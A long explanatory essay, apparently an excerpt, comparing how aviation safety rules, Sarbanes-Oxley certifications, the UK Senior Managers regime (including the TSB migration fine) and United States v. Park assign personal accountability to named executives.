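Under the annex, the accountable executive answers, on the organisation's behalf, for an effective safety management system. Managers can delegate responsibilities but not accountability. The accountable executive can therefore have the safety manager run the system but still has to answer for whether it works.

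The amendment adds "resources" to the title of the framework's first component, which previously mentioned only safety policy and objectives. It also puts more emphasis on hazards at the interfaces between organisations, and lets states require safety management systems in other parts of aviation, such as ground handling. But the annex still does not require the accountable executive to control a budget.

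The US rules are in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*. They require the accountable executive to be the final authority over the operations that the FAA has authorised, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety performance.

| | EU and UK repair stations | Annex 19 | US Part 5 |
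|---|---|---|---|
| Power over money | Authority to ensure that the station can finance its work | Not specified | Control of the financial resources |
| Power over staff | Must ensure that enough are available | Not specified | Control of the human resources |
| Who runs the safety system | A nominated safety manager | A safety manager | "Sufficient management personnel" |
| Checks on compliance | A manager independent of maintenance | Internal audit suggested as one method | Audits, with no separate independent post |

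On paper, the US has the strictest test of financial power. An executive who has to ask a chief executive for money does not clearly "control" it, whereas in Europe access to the chief executive and a funding allocation can be enough. The European rules are stricter about the managers below the accountable executive, especially the independent auditor.

Until the FAA extended it in 2024, Part 5 applied only to the larger airlines that operate under Part 121 of the regulations. It now also covers charter and commuter airlines, operators of sightseeing flights, companies that hold the approvals for both the design and the production of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and some companies that license a design. New charter and sightseeing operators must have a safety management system from the start, but existing ones have until 28 May 2027. Existing manufacturers generally have the same deadline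 and had to send the FAA a plan by November 2024. Those that hold both approvals must also send it a summary of confidential employee reports every six months.

A business in which one pilot does everything is exempt from several requirements, including the one to appoint safety managers. It still needs an accountable executive, who will presumably be the pilot.

Part 5 does not cover repair stations, although Annex 19 covers those that serve airlines or helicopter operators carrying passengers or cargo internationally. A US repair station still needs an accountable manager under the separate 2001 rule, but that rule's definition of the role does not specifically mention money.

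### Accepting the person, and losing them

A British bank may wait months for regulators to vet a new chief executive. Aviation authorities vet accountable managers much less thoroughly. In the United States, the organisation designates its own accountable executive, according to FAA guidance for inspectors (2026).

In Britain, the CAA accepts a repair station's accountable manager by approving the station's exposition, which contains a commitment signed by the manager. Other nominated persons each need a separate form. The UK CAA's *AMC 145.B.20(1) Initial approval*, guidance written for an earlier version of the maintenance rules, sets out this procedure. It also allows the CAA to reject someone if there is clear evidence that they abused a senior post at another approved organisation by breaking the rules. That standard is hard to meet, and it would not exclude a newcomer to aviation who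 was unsuited to the job.

The signed commitment states that the regulator can limit, suspend or revoke the station's approval if the station does not meet its obligations. The form in the UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.70(a)(1) Maintenance organisation exposition (MOE)* also has a line for the chief executive. A chief executive who makes someone else the accountable manager would therefore find it hard to claim ignorance of what the role involves.

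The UK CAA must also meet the accountable manager of a new continuing-airworthiness organisation at least once before issuing the certificate. Under the CAA's *CAMO.B.310 Initial certification procedure*, the meeting is meant to ensure that the manager understands the process and the reason for signing. An inspector could also use it to check whether the manager has any real power, for example by asking who approved the last large purchase, though the rule does not require this.

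Regulators are much stricter about an empty post. UK CAA inspectors grade breaches as level 1 or level 2, and an organisation usually has up to three months to correct a level 2 breach. Level 1 is for significant breaches that lower safety or seriously endanger flight. *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations* classes the lack of an accountable manager as level 1, along with falsified documents. The CAA must then act immediately to prohibit or limit the repair station's activities, and can suspend or revoke its certificate. *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* applies the same rule to airlines.

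In practice the CAA has some discretion. Its *Airworthiness finding level and safety severity guidance* says that inspectors may first look into the circumstances of a vacancy, including the risks and any interim measures, so an orderly handover is unlikely to close a business. A missing nominated person can also lead to a level 1 finding if the organisation has no deputy and cannot make suitable temporary arrangements.

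An airline has particular reason to plan for a vacancy. One person must be accountable manager for both its flying and its continuing airworthiness, so a single resignation empties both posts. If the CAA then suspended the airworthiness certificate, the airline's operating certificate would also become invalid, according to the UK CAA's *AMC1 CAMO.A.300(a)(1) Continuing airworthiness management exposition (CAME)*. This gives the whole company a reason to keep the post filled, although it could satisfy the rule by quickly appointing someone weak.

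### Where the design can fail

The most serious weakness arises when the accountable manager lacks real control of the budget. Suppose the managing director of a British repair station is its accountable manager and, when the CAA approves the station, has enough money for the year. In June, the station's foreign parent company freezes recruitment. The managing director is still the accountable manager and can still call the group's chief executive, but can no longer replace an inspector who leaves.

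Under the guidance, a station should show that an accountable manager who is not the chief executive has the necessary funding, but the guidance sets no amount or duration for it. It also fits this case poorly because the managing director is the chief executive of the approved station. British banking rules can bring an influential executive at a parent company into the regime, whereas the aviation rules for repair stations depend more on the accountable manager to argue with the parent, reduce the station's work to match its staff, or resign.

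A regulator could learn more about who controls the budget from the station's staffing plan than from its organisation chart. EASA expects stations to review the plan at least every three months. If each review shows the same shortage of inspectors, and the accountable manager has asked for money each time without getting it, someone else controls the budget.

There is little published evidence on how often this happens. An EASA working group surveyed airlines while the European safety management rules were still in draft. Only nine operators replied, and most of them gave ultimate accountability for safety to the accountable manager, who in some cases was the chief executive. The group had little confidence in the results. The survey also recorded who was accountable for safety, which does not establish who could spend money.

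One person can also be accountable manager for several organisations, and the guidance for repair stations sets no maximum. This makes sense for an airline and its own continuing-airworthiness organisation, because the same person can weigh the cost of a cancelled flight against the need for a repair. It is harder to justify for someone who runs six repair stations in different countries and visits each twice a year. The UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.AOC.135(a) Personnel requirements* covers a similar case, a person holding several posts in one airline, and tells inspectors to consider both competence and the capacity to do all the work. It would be sensible for inspectors to consider both for an accountable manager with several organisations too.

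Shared posts can also create a conflict of interest. Someone who is accountable manager for both an airline and the repair station it uses acts as customer and supplier. If the airline wants an aircraft back before the station's inspectors want to release it, the station has no separate executive who can refuse.

Contracting work out divides authority between two accountable managers. An airline's accountable manager answers for the airworthiness of its aircraft but does not employ the contractor's mechanics. The rules provide several safeguards. In Britain, the person who manages an airline's continuing airworthiness cannot work for the airline's contracted repair station unless the CAA specifically agrees. A repair station that passes work to another must check that the second station keeps to the contract, and the first station's compliance monitoring manager can inspect subcontractors.

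These safeguards help the customer check the contractor's work, but the customer may itself cause the hazard. Suppose Doyle missed the hydraulic fitting because the airline's contract allowed only six hours for the job. The contractor's accountable manager can hire more inspectors but cannot extend the deadline without the airline's agreement. The airline's accountable manager can extend it but may never see Doyle's report.

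Annex 19 therefore requires organisations to look for hazards at their interfaces with others. Part 5 goes further and requires an organisation that finds a hazard in its operating environment to notify any other that could help deal with it. But this duty applies only to organisations that must have a safety management system under Part 5. A US airline that discovers the problem with the deadline must warn the repair station, but Part 5 does not require the repair station to warn the airline.

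## Making executives sign: Sarbanes-Oxley certification

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to reaffirm their responsibilities by signing a certification with each annual and quarterly report, usually four times a year. Each signature covers one document, so investigators know what the officer vouched for and when. British senior managers and aviation accountable managers instead accept their responsibilities when they take up the job.

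The officers sign two statements with each report. Section 302 of the Act directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require a detailed certification, and section 906 added a shorter one backed by criminal penalties. Section 304 can make the same two officers repay part of their earnings if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

### What the officers state under section 302

Section 302, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), lists what the officers must certify. The SEC turned the list into a standard form, which FindLaw's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update*, a 2003 memo by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, reproduces in full. In plain words, each officer makes these statements:

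| Statement | Limited to what the officer knows? |
|---|---|
| I have reviewed this report | No |
| It contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and omits nothing that would make it misleading | Yes |
| The financial statements fairly present the company's finances | Yes |
| My fellow officer and I are responsible for the company's controls, and have designed them, evaluated them and disclosed important changes | No |
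| We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the accounting controls, and about any fraud by managers or key control staff | No, but based on the latest evaluation |

Officers can say they have reviewed a report only if they have read and understood the entire filing, according to another guide on FindLaw. A chief executive trained as an engineer must therefore understand the notes on pensions as well as the pages about products.

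A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. A company that reports record sales but leaves out the bankruptcy of its largest customer may mislead investors even if every figure is correct. The statement about fair presentation does not mention accounting rules, so it could still be untrue if the accounts follow every rule but give a false picture.

The statement about controls covers two overlapping systems. Disclosure controls are the procedures for collecting the information the company must report and getting it to senior management in time to decide what to disclose. Internal control over financial reporting is the system that keeps the accounts reliable, for example by requiring a second person to approve large payments. If a customer threatens to sue, disclosure controls should bring the threat to the officers' attention even before anyone makes an accounting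 entry.

The officers evaluate disclosure controls for every report. Management assesses internal control over financial reporting once a year, under section 404 of the Act, and must state whether it is effective, not just that it has found no sign of a problem. Management cannot call the system effective if it has found a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves more than a low risk of a material error going unnoticed. Officers must tell the auditors and the audit committee about less serious flaws, called significant deficiencies, but the company does not have to publish them.

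The certifying executives must tell the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud by managers or by employees with a key role in internal controls, however small the sum. A $500 theft by a payroll supervisor may therefore matter more than a $5,000 theft by a warehouse worker, because the supervisor can also alter the records.

### Section 906 and the two kinds of false signature

The section 906 statement is much shorter. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2002), the officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. The required wording has no "based on my knowledge", but knowledge matters for the penalties:

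| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a report while knowing that it does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| Wilfully certifying a report while knowing the same thing | $5 million | 20 years |

Both offences require the officer to know that the report does not meet the requirements. The section does not define "willfully". In US criminal law the word often means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though courts read it differently in different statutes. On that reading, a finance chief who signs an inflated report to deceive a lender, aware that this is a crime, would commit the greater offence, while one who wrongly believes that the law allows a correction next quarter might commit only the lesser. The two offences are hard to tell apart in practice, because most officers who know that a report breaks the rules will also know that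 they should not certify it.

*Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), a law review comment, called the certifications under sections 302 and 906 redundant and confusing, and urged Congress to merge them. They overlap because executives vouch for fair presentation in both, but only the section 302 certification covers controls, and only section 906 has its own criminal penalties.

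Despite its title, the section 906 provision sets no penalty for an officer who refuses to sign. Being able to refuse gives a finance chief some power in an argument over the accounts, because both certifications are required exhibits and the report would be incomplete without them.

### Repaying bonuses under section 304

Section 304 applies when a company has to restate its accounts because, "as a result of misconduct", it seriously broke a financial reporting requirement. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay the company any bonus, other incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published or filed the faulty document, plus any profit from selling the company's securities in that period. They keep their basic salaries, and the SEC can exempt people from these repayments.

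Suppose a company files a false report in May. Its chief executive makes a $500,000 profit on company shares in September and receives a $2 million bonus in February. If misconduct led to the error and the company restates the report, the chief executive owes $2.5 million. Under the section, the chief executive must repay the entire bonus, even if the error increased it only slightly.

The text does not specify whose misconduct counts or require the officer to have known of the error. Read literally, it could cost a chief executive a year's bonus because of a subordinate's fraud. Section 906 is quite different because it punishes only an officer who knew.

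### How companies support the signature

The chief executive of a company with 20,000 employees cannot personally check its sales invoices, so the officers who sign depend on a chain of people who collect information, question it and pass it up.

Many companies use a disclosure committee to manage the later stages. It typically includes the head of accounting, the chief lawyer and the person who deals with investors. They read drafts of the report, decide which problems are important enough to disclose, and brief the two officers before they sign. Section 302 requires controls that bring material information to the officers, but does not mention a committee.

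Companies also ask lower-level managers for sub-certifications, signed assurances about the parts of the business they run. A regional manager might confirm that the region's sales are genuine, and a divisional finance chief might confirm that staff carried out the required checks. In *SOX 302 Certifications*, a 2007 article in the *New York Law Journal*, the lawyer Robert Zito explained that the law does not require these documents. He attributed them to lawyers, accountants and consultants, and observed that they were growing longer and more complex each year.

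Zito thought sub-certifications could help show that a company had adequate controls, but doubted that they would protect the chief executive and chief financial officer from liability after a restatement. He also doubted that they prevented fraud. In a case against the hospital company Tenet Healthcare, the SEC alleged that senior executives had hidden how far the company's profits depended on a loophole in Medicare payments. Those executives had signed sub-certifications themselves. Sub-certifications can alert senior officers to problems they don't know about, but they do little when senior people are running the scheme.

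### An example: a sale that was not a sale

Suppose a listed US company makes industrial pumps. Paul Renner, its sales manager for the Midwest, is about to miss his first-quarter target. On 29 March he ships $4 million of pumps to a distributor that normally buys about $1 million a quarter. He promises by email that the distributor need not pay until it resells the pumps and can return any unsold ones by 15 June.

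On those terms the company has probably not made a sale yet, but Renner enters one. The pumps cost $2.4 million to make, so the entry adds $1.6 million to profit. The company is about to report a pre-tax profit of $10 million for the quarter, when the correct figure is $8.4 million. (The company, its staff and the figures are fictional.)

The entry passes through several hands before the officers sign in early May:

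| Point in the chain | How someone could catch it | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Order desk | A clerk asks for all correspondence about the deal | The clerk sees only the standard contract, with its normal payment terms |
| Regional finance | The controller, Marta Klein, notices the size of the order and phones the distributor | Klein asks only Renner, who says the distributor has a big customer waiting |
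| Renner's sub-certification | The form asks about side promises, and he admits to one | The form asks only whether his figures are accurate, or he lies |
| Klein's sub-certification | She records her doubts about the order | She signs without comment because she has no proof |
| Disclosure committee | A member asks to see the details behind Klein's note | A summary reduces her note to "timing of some Midwest orders" |
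| Outside accountants | They ask why unpaid invoices have jumped | They accept the company's explanation, since a quarterly review is less thorough than an audit |
| The two officers | The chief financial officer asks why sales surged in the last days of March | The $4 million is only 2% of the company's revenue, and nobody asks |

If Renner's form asks whether he has promised any customer a right of return or delayed payment, he must either disclose the email or lie about it in writing. He may persuade himself that he can sign honestly if the form only asks him to confirm that his region's results are accurate to the best of his knowledge. Section 302 applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, so Renner would not breach it by signing a false sub-certification, but he could still be dismissed or charged with fraud.

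Klein may be the only person who is both suspicious and willing to say so. People who summarize her doubts for a busier audience can understate them. She will also find it harder to raise them if her boss is the head of sales, whose bonus depends on the same $4 million. The company could reduce both risks by having her report to the chief financial officer and sending the committee her original note.

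If no one catches the entry, the officers will have signed a report that overstates profit by 19%. But they did not know about the email, so their statements about accuracy were true as worded, and they committed no crime under section 906. Their statement about controls is easier to challenge. The controls had an obvious gap if the order desk never asked about side promises, but they may have been sensible if it did ask and Renner lied.

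In June the distributor sends back most of the pumps. The finance department has to explain the returns, and the officers have to consider whether to restate the first quarter. If the company restates, and Renner's deception counts as misconduct, the officers could lose their bonuses under section 304, even though they could not go to prison under section 906.

### Does the knowledge qualifier reward not asking?

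Without the words "based on my knowledge", officers would guarantee the honesty of everyone who contributes to the accounts. The pump company's finance chief would have signed a false statement because Renner hid an email. Careful people might refuse the job on those terms, leaving it to less careful ones.

However, the same words can give executives a reason not to investigate. Suppose the finance chief has noticed that Midwest sales always surge in the last three days of a quarter. She can sign if she doesn't phone Klein, but if she phones and learns about the email, she cannot honestly sign until the company corrects the accounts, which may cause it to miss its profit forecast. British bankers similarly pleaded ignorance to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, and Lacey and colleagues wrote of the need to deter American executives who turn a "blind eye" to false accounting.

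The Act addresses claims of ignorance mainly through the statement about controls. This statement is not limited to the officers' knowledge. In it, they say that they have designed procedures, or supervised their design, to make sure that material information reaches them. An officer who later says that nobody told her must explain why those procedures failed.

A certification is most useful against an officer who received a warning. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), which Zito discusses, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected investors' argument that a false certification was itself evidence of intent to deceive. It held that a certification supports a claim of intent only if, because of glaring accounting irregularities or other "red flags", the signer had reason to know of a material misstatement or should have suspected one. Another federal appeals court accepted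 this reading in 2007.

A trial court had considered the point more directly in a case against the security company Watchguard. The investors argued that Congress had meant to stop officers from using a "head-in-the-sand" defence. The judge agreed that the Act made it somewhat more reasonable to infer that an ignorant officer had been deliberately reckless. But the signature alone was not enough, and investors still had to present facts that strongly suggested such recklessness.

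These rulings concern private lawsuits, in which Congress has deliberately set a high bar for investors, but they show when an officer is exposed to liability. If Klein's full note reached the finance chief, it could count as a red flag. If the committee's summary left out the important part, the finance chief would have a much better defence, even though the company's controls had worked less well.

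The duty to maintain controls ought to deal with that second case, but it is hard to enforce. Internal controls only have to provide reasonable assurance, so one successful lie does not prove that they were inadequate. Companies must also keep records that support their assessment of those controls. An investigator can easily show that records are missing, but it is harder to fault a large set of competent tests that happened not to cover orders placed at the end of a quarter.

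Officers also influence how thoroughly the company checks its internal control. Management cannot call internal control effective once it has found a material weakness, so a superficial assessment can produce a better-looking report than a thorough one. A superficial assessment is riskier for management at larger companies, where an outside auditor must examine internal control each year and give a separate opinion, known as an attestation.

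Criminal law does little to close the gap. An officer who neglects controls, and so never learns that the report is false, lacks the knowledge that section 906 requires. The SEC can still take civil action, and Zito notes that false certifications can help it show that someone is unfit to run a public company. *Executive Certification Requirements* proposed making recklessness a crime, which would probably cover the finance chief who saw the surge in sales and chose not to phone Klein.

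The comment argued that a recklessness standard would make company reports more accurate and reduce the overall cost of obtaining reliable information. But a jury judges with hindsight, and after reading Renner's email it may find the March surge far more suspicious than it looked in May. Officers who feared such a jury might pay for many checks designed to protect themselves rather than to find false sales.

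Section 304 is a simpler remedy, because an officer gains less from staying ignorant if the bonus is at risk anyway. But it depends on a restatement, so someone must first find the error and the company must correct it. The Act is strong against an officer who ignores a clear warning, but considerably weaker against one who tolerates a system in which warnings seldom arrive.

### Proposals to change how often officers sign

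In May 2026, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* proposed letting companies report to investors twice a year instead of four times. A company could tick a box on its annual report to file one six-month report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. It would choose again each year and could not switch partway through.

Officers would certify the new semiannual form under sections 302 and 906, as they now certify quarterly reports, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*. The wording and penalties would therefore stay the same, but officers at companies that chose the new schedule would certify two reports a year instead of four. Many foreign companies with shares listed in the United States already file no quarterly reports, so their officers generally certify only the annual report.

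The SEC expects less frequent reporting to save companies money and give managers more time to run the business. In a 2019 survey by the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, 75% of 183 listed companies thought that they or their investors would benefit. Their support is not surprising, because companies bear the cost of reporting. The SEC asked the public whether less frequent certification would affect investors, and whether errors, fraud and weak controls might take longer to discover.

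Under the new schedule, Renner's entry would not have led the officers to certify a false profit. The distributor returned most of the pumps by 15 June, before the six-month period ended, so the half-year report could have been roughly correct even though nobody had caught Renner.

Investors might still have seen the false figure, because companies often announce quarterly results in a press release. The SEC's proposal would let companies that report twice a year keep issuing these releases. Officers do not sign the section 302 form for a press release, and the SEC does not require an outside accountant to review one. A certified report on the same quarter is now due within 45 days of the quarter's end. Under the proposal, a company could announce its first-quarter profit in April and file no certified report until August. Laws against fraud would still apply to the announcement.

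Fewer reports could also reduce the temptation to cheat, since there would be fewer deadlines when a missed forecast became public. That would not help much at the pump company if it still set Renner quarterly targets.

Public comments were due by 6 July 2026. *Back to School Edition* (2026), an August post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, predicted that the SEC might adopt the change around the November midterm elections. But on 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described it as a proposal and argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

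Another SEC proposal would keep the signing schedule but remove a check on what officers sign. Only the largest companies would still need an auditor to attest to their internal controls, Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The SEC would also raise the threshold for that group from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. Management would still have to assess the controls itself, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

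*ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, from the Center for Audit Quality, cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies that now need the attestation would become exempt. The Center represents auditors, who would lose work, but the estimate is the SEC's own. The change would save newly exempt companies money. It would also mean that their officers assess internal control without a separate opinion from an auditor, so officers who would prefer not to find a weakness would have less reason to fear that someone else might find it.

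## The test for blame: what the named person should have done

British financial regulators can fine a senior manager who should have prevented a breach and did not. Unlike prosecutors under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they do not have to show that the manager knew about it. Arguments about blame therefore mostly concern what a reasonable person in that job would have done.

### The duty of responsibility

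Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA or PRA can find a senior manager guilty of misconduct if:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

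The regulator must prove all three elements. As the FCA puts it, managers do not need to show that they took reasonable steps.

Harm to customers is not enough to prove the first element, a breach by the firm, because a firm can harm customers without breaking a rule. Even if a regulator has already found against the firm, the manager can argue that no breach occurred. According to *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* in the FCA's handbook, such a finding does not bind a manager who took no part in the proceedings.

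For the second element, regulators consult the manager's statement of responsibilities and the firm's map, and use minutes, emails and phone recordings to see how the firm worked in practice. At the invented bank that was moving two million accounts, Ruth Lowe's statement covered outsourcing. But if emails showed that Sanjay Mehta's engineers had taken over the checks on the supplier's data centres, regulators could hold Mehta responsible for those checks.

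The third element causes most of the difficulty. The FCA compares the manager with a competent senior manager in the same position, at the same time and in the same circumstances. This is meant to prevent judgement by hindsight. The FCA lists 18 considerations, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | What the FCA considers |
|---|---|
| The job | Whether the role was executive or non-executive, how complex the firm was, and how long the manager had been in post |
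| Information | Whether the manager weighed the available information carefully, challenged it where appropriate and reached a reasonable conclusion |
| Expertise | Whether the manager asked for explanations and, where necessary, independent expert advice |
| Warnings | What the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns and possible breaches, and how quickly he or she acted |
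| Delegation | Whether it was reasonable to delegate, whether the deputy was suitable, and whether the manager supervised the work |
| Organisation | Whether reporting lines were clear, controls were adequate and the firm checked that staff were competent |
| Joint decisions | Whether the manager learned the relevant facts before taking part |
| Growth and profit | Whether the manager assessed the risks of expansion and watched unusually profitable activities |
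| Rules and handovers | Whether the manager followed the firm's procedures and the law, and arranged an orderly transition |

The list is not exhaustive, and the FCA does not rank the items. If Mehta had taken over technology three weeks before the move, regulators would probably expect less of him than of someone who had planned it for two years. He would still have to ask about any problems in his predecessor's handover note. The FCA does assure managers that it will not act against anyone for conduct that it considers in line with its guidance at the time.

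Regulators can also act against the same manager by showing that the manager broke a conduct rule or was "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach. In each case they can impose a fine of any size, suspend or restrict the manager's approval for up to two years, or publish a statement of the misconduct. They also have a separate power to ban people who are not fit and proper.

### The presumption that never took effect

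The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted managers to carry the burden of proof, and Parliament agreed in 2013. Once a regulator had shown that a bank had broken a rule in a manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. This presumption of responsibility, often called the "reverse burden of proof", was due to take effect in March 2016.

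The government dropped the presumption in October 2015. Under the changes set out in HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), managers still had to take reasonable steps, but regulators had to prove that a manager had failed to do so. The government was about to extend the regime from fewer than 1,000 banks, building societies and credit unions to almost 60,000 other firms. Most of these were much smaller than banks, and the Treasury thought the presumption would be disproportionate for them. George Osborne, the finance minister, told MPs that keeping it for banks alone would have created "a bit of a dog's breakfast", according to Central Banking's *UK's Osborne defends 'middle way' struck by BoE bill*.

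That December, opposition members of the House of Lords tried to save the presumption, and Hansard (2015), the official record of Parliament's debates, includes their arguments. Lord Sharkey, a Liberal Democrat, said that regulators had always known who ran each department but lacked evidence, because executives could say "I didn't know" and no documents proved otherwise. He cited Barclays, where he said staff had bought a safe to keep incriminating papers out of sight. He also thought that the FCA could not match the banks' lawyers.

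His colleague Baroness Kramer expected the presumption to change banks' culture, because every head of department would know that he or she was "on the line". She doubted ministers' suggestion that the regime would be tougher without it. If that were true, she said, bankers would be asking her to keep it, and none had.

Lord Brennan, a Labour peer, compared bankers with employers in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL]* (2015). British employers accused of endangering their workers must show that they did everything reasonably practicable to protect them, and they can go to prison if they fail. Brennan asked why bankers should not have to do as much for their customers.

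The former judge Lord Brown replied that the presumption would resolve doubtful cases against the accused. He accepted reverse burdens for regulatory offences that carry little disgrace, but regarded this one as serious misconduct. The barrister Lord Pannick thought the presumption was unnecessary as well as unfair. He said regulators could demand documents and, if a manager had none, use their absence to prove a failure to take reasonable steps.

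Lord Turnbull had signed the Commission's report but had since changed his mind. He cited the barrister Andrew Green's recent review of why regulators had acted against only one person over the failure of the bank HBOS. The staff interviewed had mainly blamed the difficulty of establishing personal liability, and Turnbull expected clearer responsibilities to solve that problem. Green had not suggested that a reverse burden would have produced more cases.

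Another worry, held by Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, was that managers would tick boxes to prove their diligence instead of changing how their firms behaved. The economist John Kay, who supported the presumption, thought this a better argument than the one about human rights. He was less sympathetic to warnings that talented managers would leave the country, and wrote in the *Financial Times* that Britain would be better off without those who could not accept responsibility for their subordinates.

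Pannick's argument is strong where any careful manager would have recorded something, such as the reasons for launching a risky product, but weaker where a conversation would have been normal. Suppose a manager says she questioned her deputy about the product every Friday, and the deputy vaguely confirms it. Under the present rule, the regulator has to show that these conversations probably did not happen or were not enough, whereas under the presumption she would have had to persuade the regulator that they happened and were enough.

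The burden of proof therefore matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. The peers disagreed about how often that would happen, and they had no cases under the new regime to settle the question. The regulators played down the change. City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* quoted Bailey as saying it "makes little difference to the substance of the new regime". Tracey McDermott, acting head of the FCA, said the presumption "could have been helpful" but was "never a panacea".

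The attempt to save it failed, and the duty of responsibility took full effect in May 2016.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved to a new platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, Sabadell. The customer data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems spread to all 550 branches. They affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. It had no practical way to go back to the Lloyds system.

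Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and the senior manager responsible for its relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in 2015. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined him.

SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and these services had repeated faults, some caused by defects that testing had missed. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could run the whole bank.

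On 5 April, just over two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to him about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. Three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed that they were ready, though SABIS had asked them only the day before. The fourth confirmed on 10 April. Most of the assurances came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

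On 17 April Abarca gave the board a written attestation. In one paragraph, he stated that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The memo recommending the move was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

The PRA concluded that the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations were partly statements of good intentions, and that Abarca had relied on them too heavily. Its findings suggest several questions that he should have put to SABIS before vouching for it:

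- Have you finished the remaining tests, and what were the results?
- Have the subcontractors completed the tasks they listed?
- How did you check their confirmations?
- What have you changed since the faults in the services that are already running?

Abarca had played a key part in postponing the move, which was originally planned for November 2017, and TSB had hired consultants who wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, but it still judged that his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position.

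The PRA started with 15% of his income of £777,357 for the previous tax year, or £116,600, and deducted 30% because he settled early. This left a fine of £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. TSB had to pay the two regulators £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

The PRA relied on a conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility. The rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. Both tests depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps, but a conduct rule case is about the manager's own breach of a rule. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the PRA criticised Abarca for the assurance he personally gave. The case left open whether the PRA would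 hold a manager liable for subordinates' failings. Because the case settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

The PRA traced the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding, and found that Abarca's failings had contributed to the disruption. It did not establish that better questions would have prevented the outage. Because the rule breach was inadequate supervision of a supplier, the PRA did not have to prove that a particular question would have exposed a particular fault.

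### When a bank fails

British law reserves a criminal offence for much worse cases. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager of a bank, building society or major investment firm can go to prison for up to seven years over a decision that causes the institution to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took or agreed to the decision, or failed to take available steps to stop it, while aware that it might cause the failure. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected.

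Abarca could not have committed this offence, because TSB survived. Even if a bank did collapse, prosecutors would have trouble linking the collapse to one decision, because a bank may fail after years of poor lending followed by a few days of withdrawals. The offence also requires that managers were aware of the risk, so it does little about those who avoid learning of a danger, a habit the Commission had complained of among bankers.

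### Rats in a warehouse: *United States v. Park*

US food and drug law is much harder on an executive who did not know enough. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. After the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore, a company lawyer told him that the local vice president was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and still found signs of rodents.

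A jury convicted Park and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to show that he had taken part in it or intended it. Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

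An executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. He must first produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This defence was unlikely to help Park. After the problems in Philadelphia, he had good reason to doubt that his subordinates were keeping the warehouses clean, yet he relied on their assurances about Baltimore. The PRA similarly criticised Abarca for accepting a supplier's assurances after earlier faults.

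The penalties can be heavier than Park's fine. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin "Jack" DeCoster and his son Peter, executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

### Fault in aviation

Aviation rules define what an accountable manager must be able to do, but mostly leave personal fault to general law. The regulator can act against a repair station's approval, but has no equivalent of the duty of responsibility to use against the manager.

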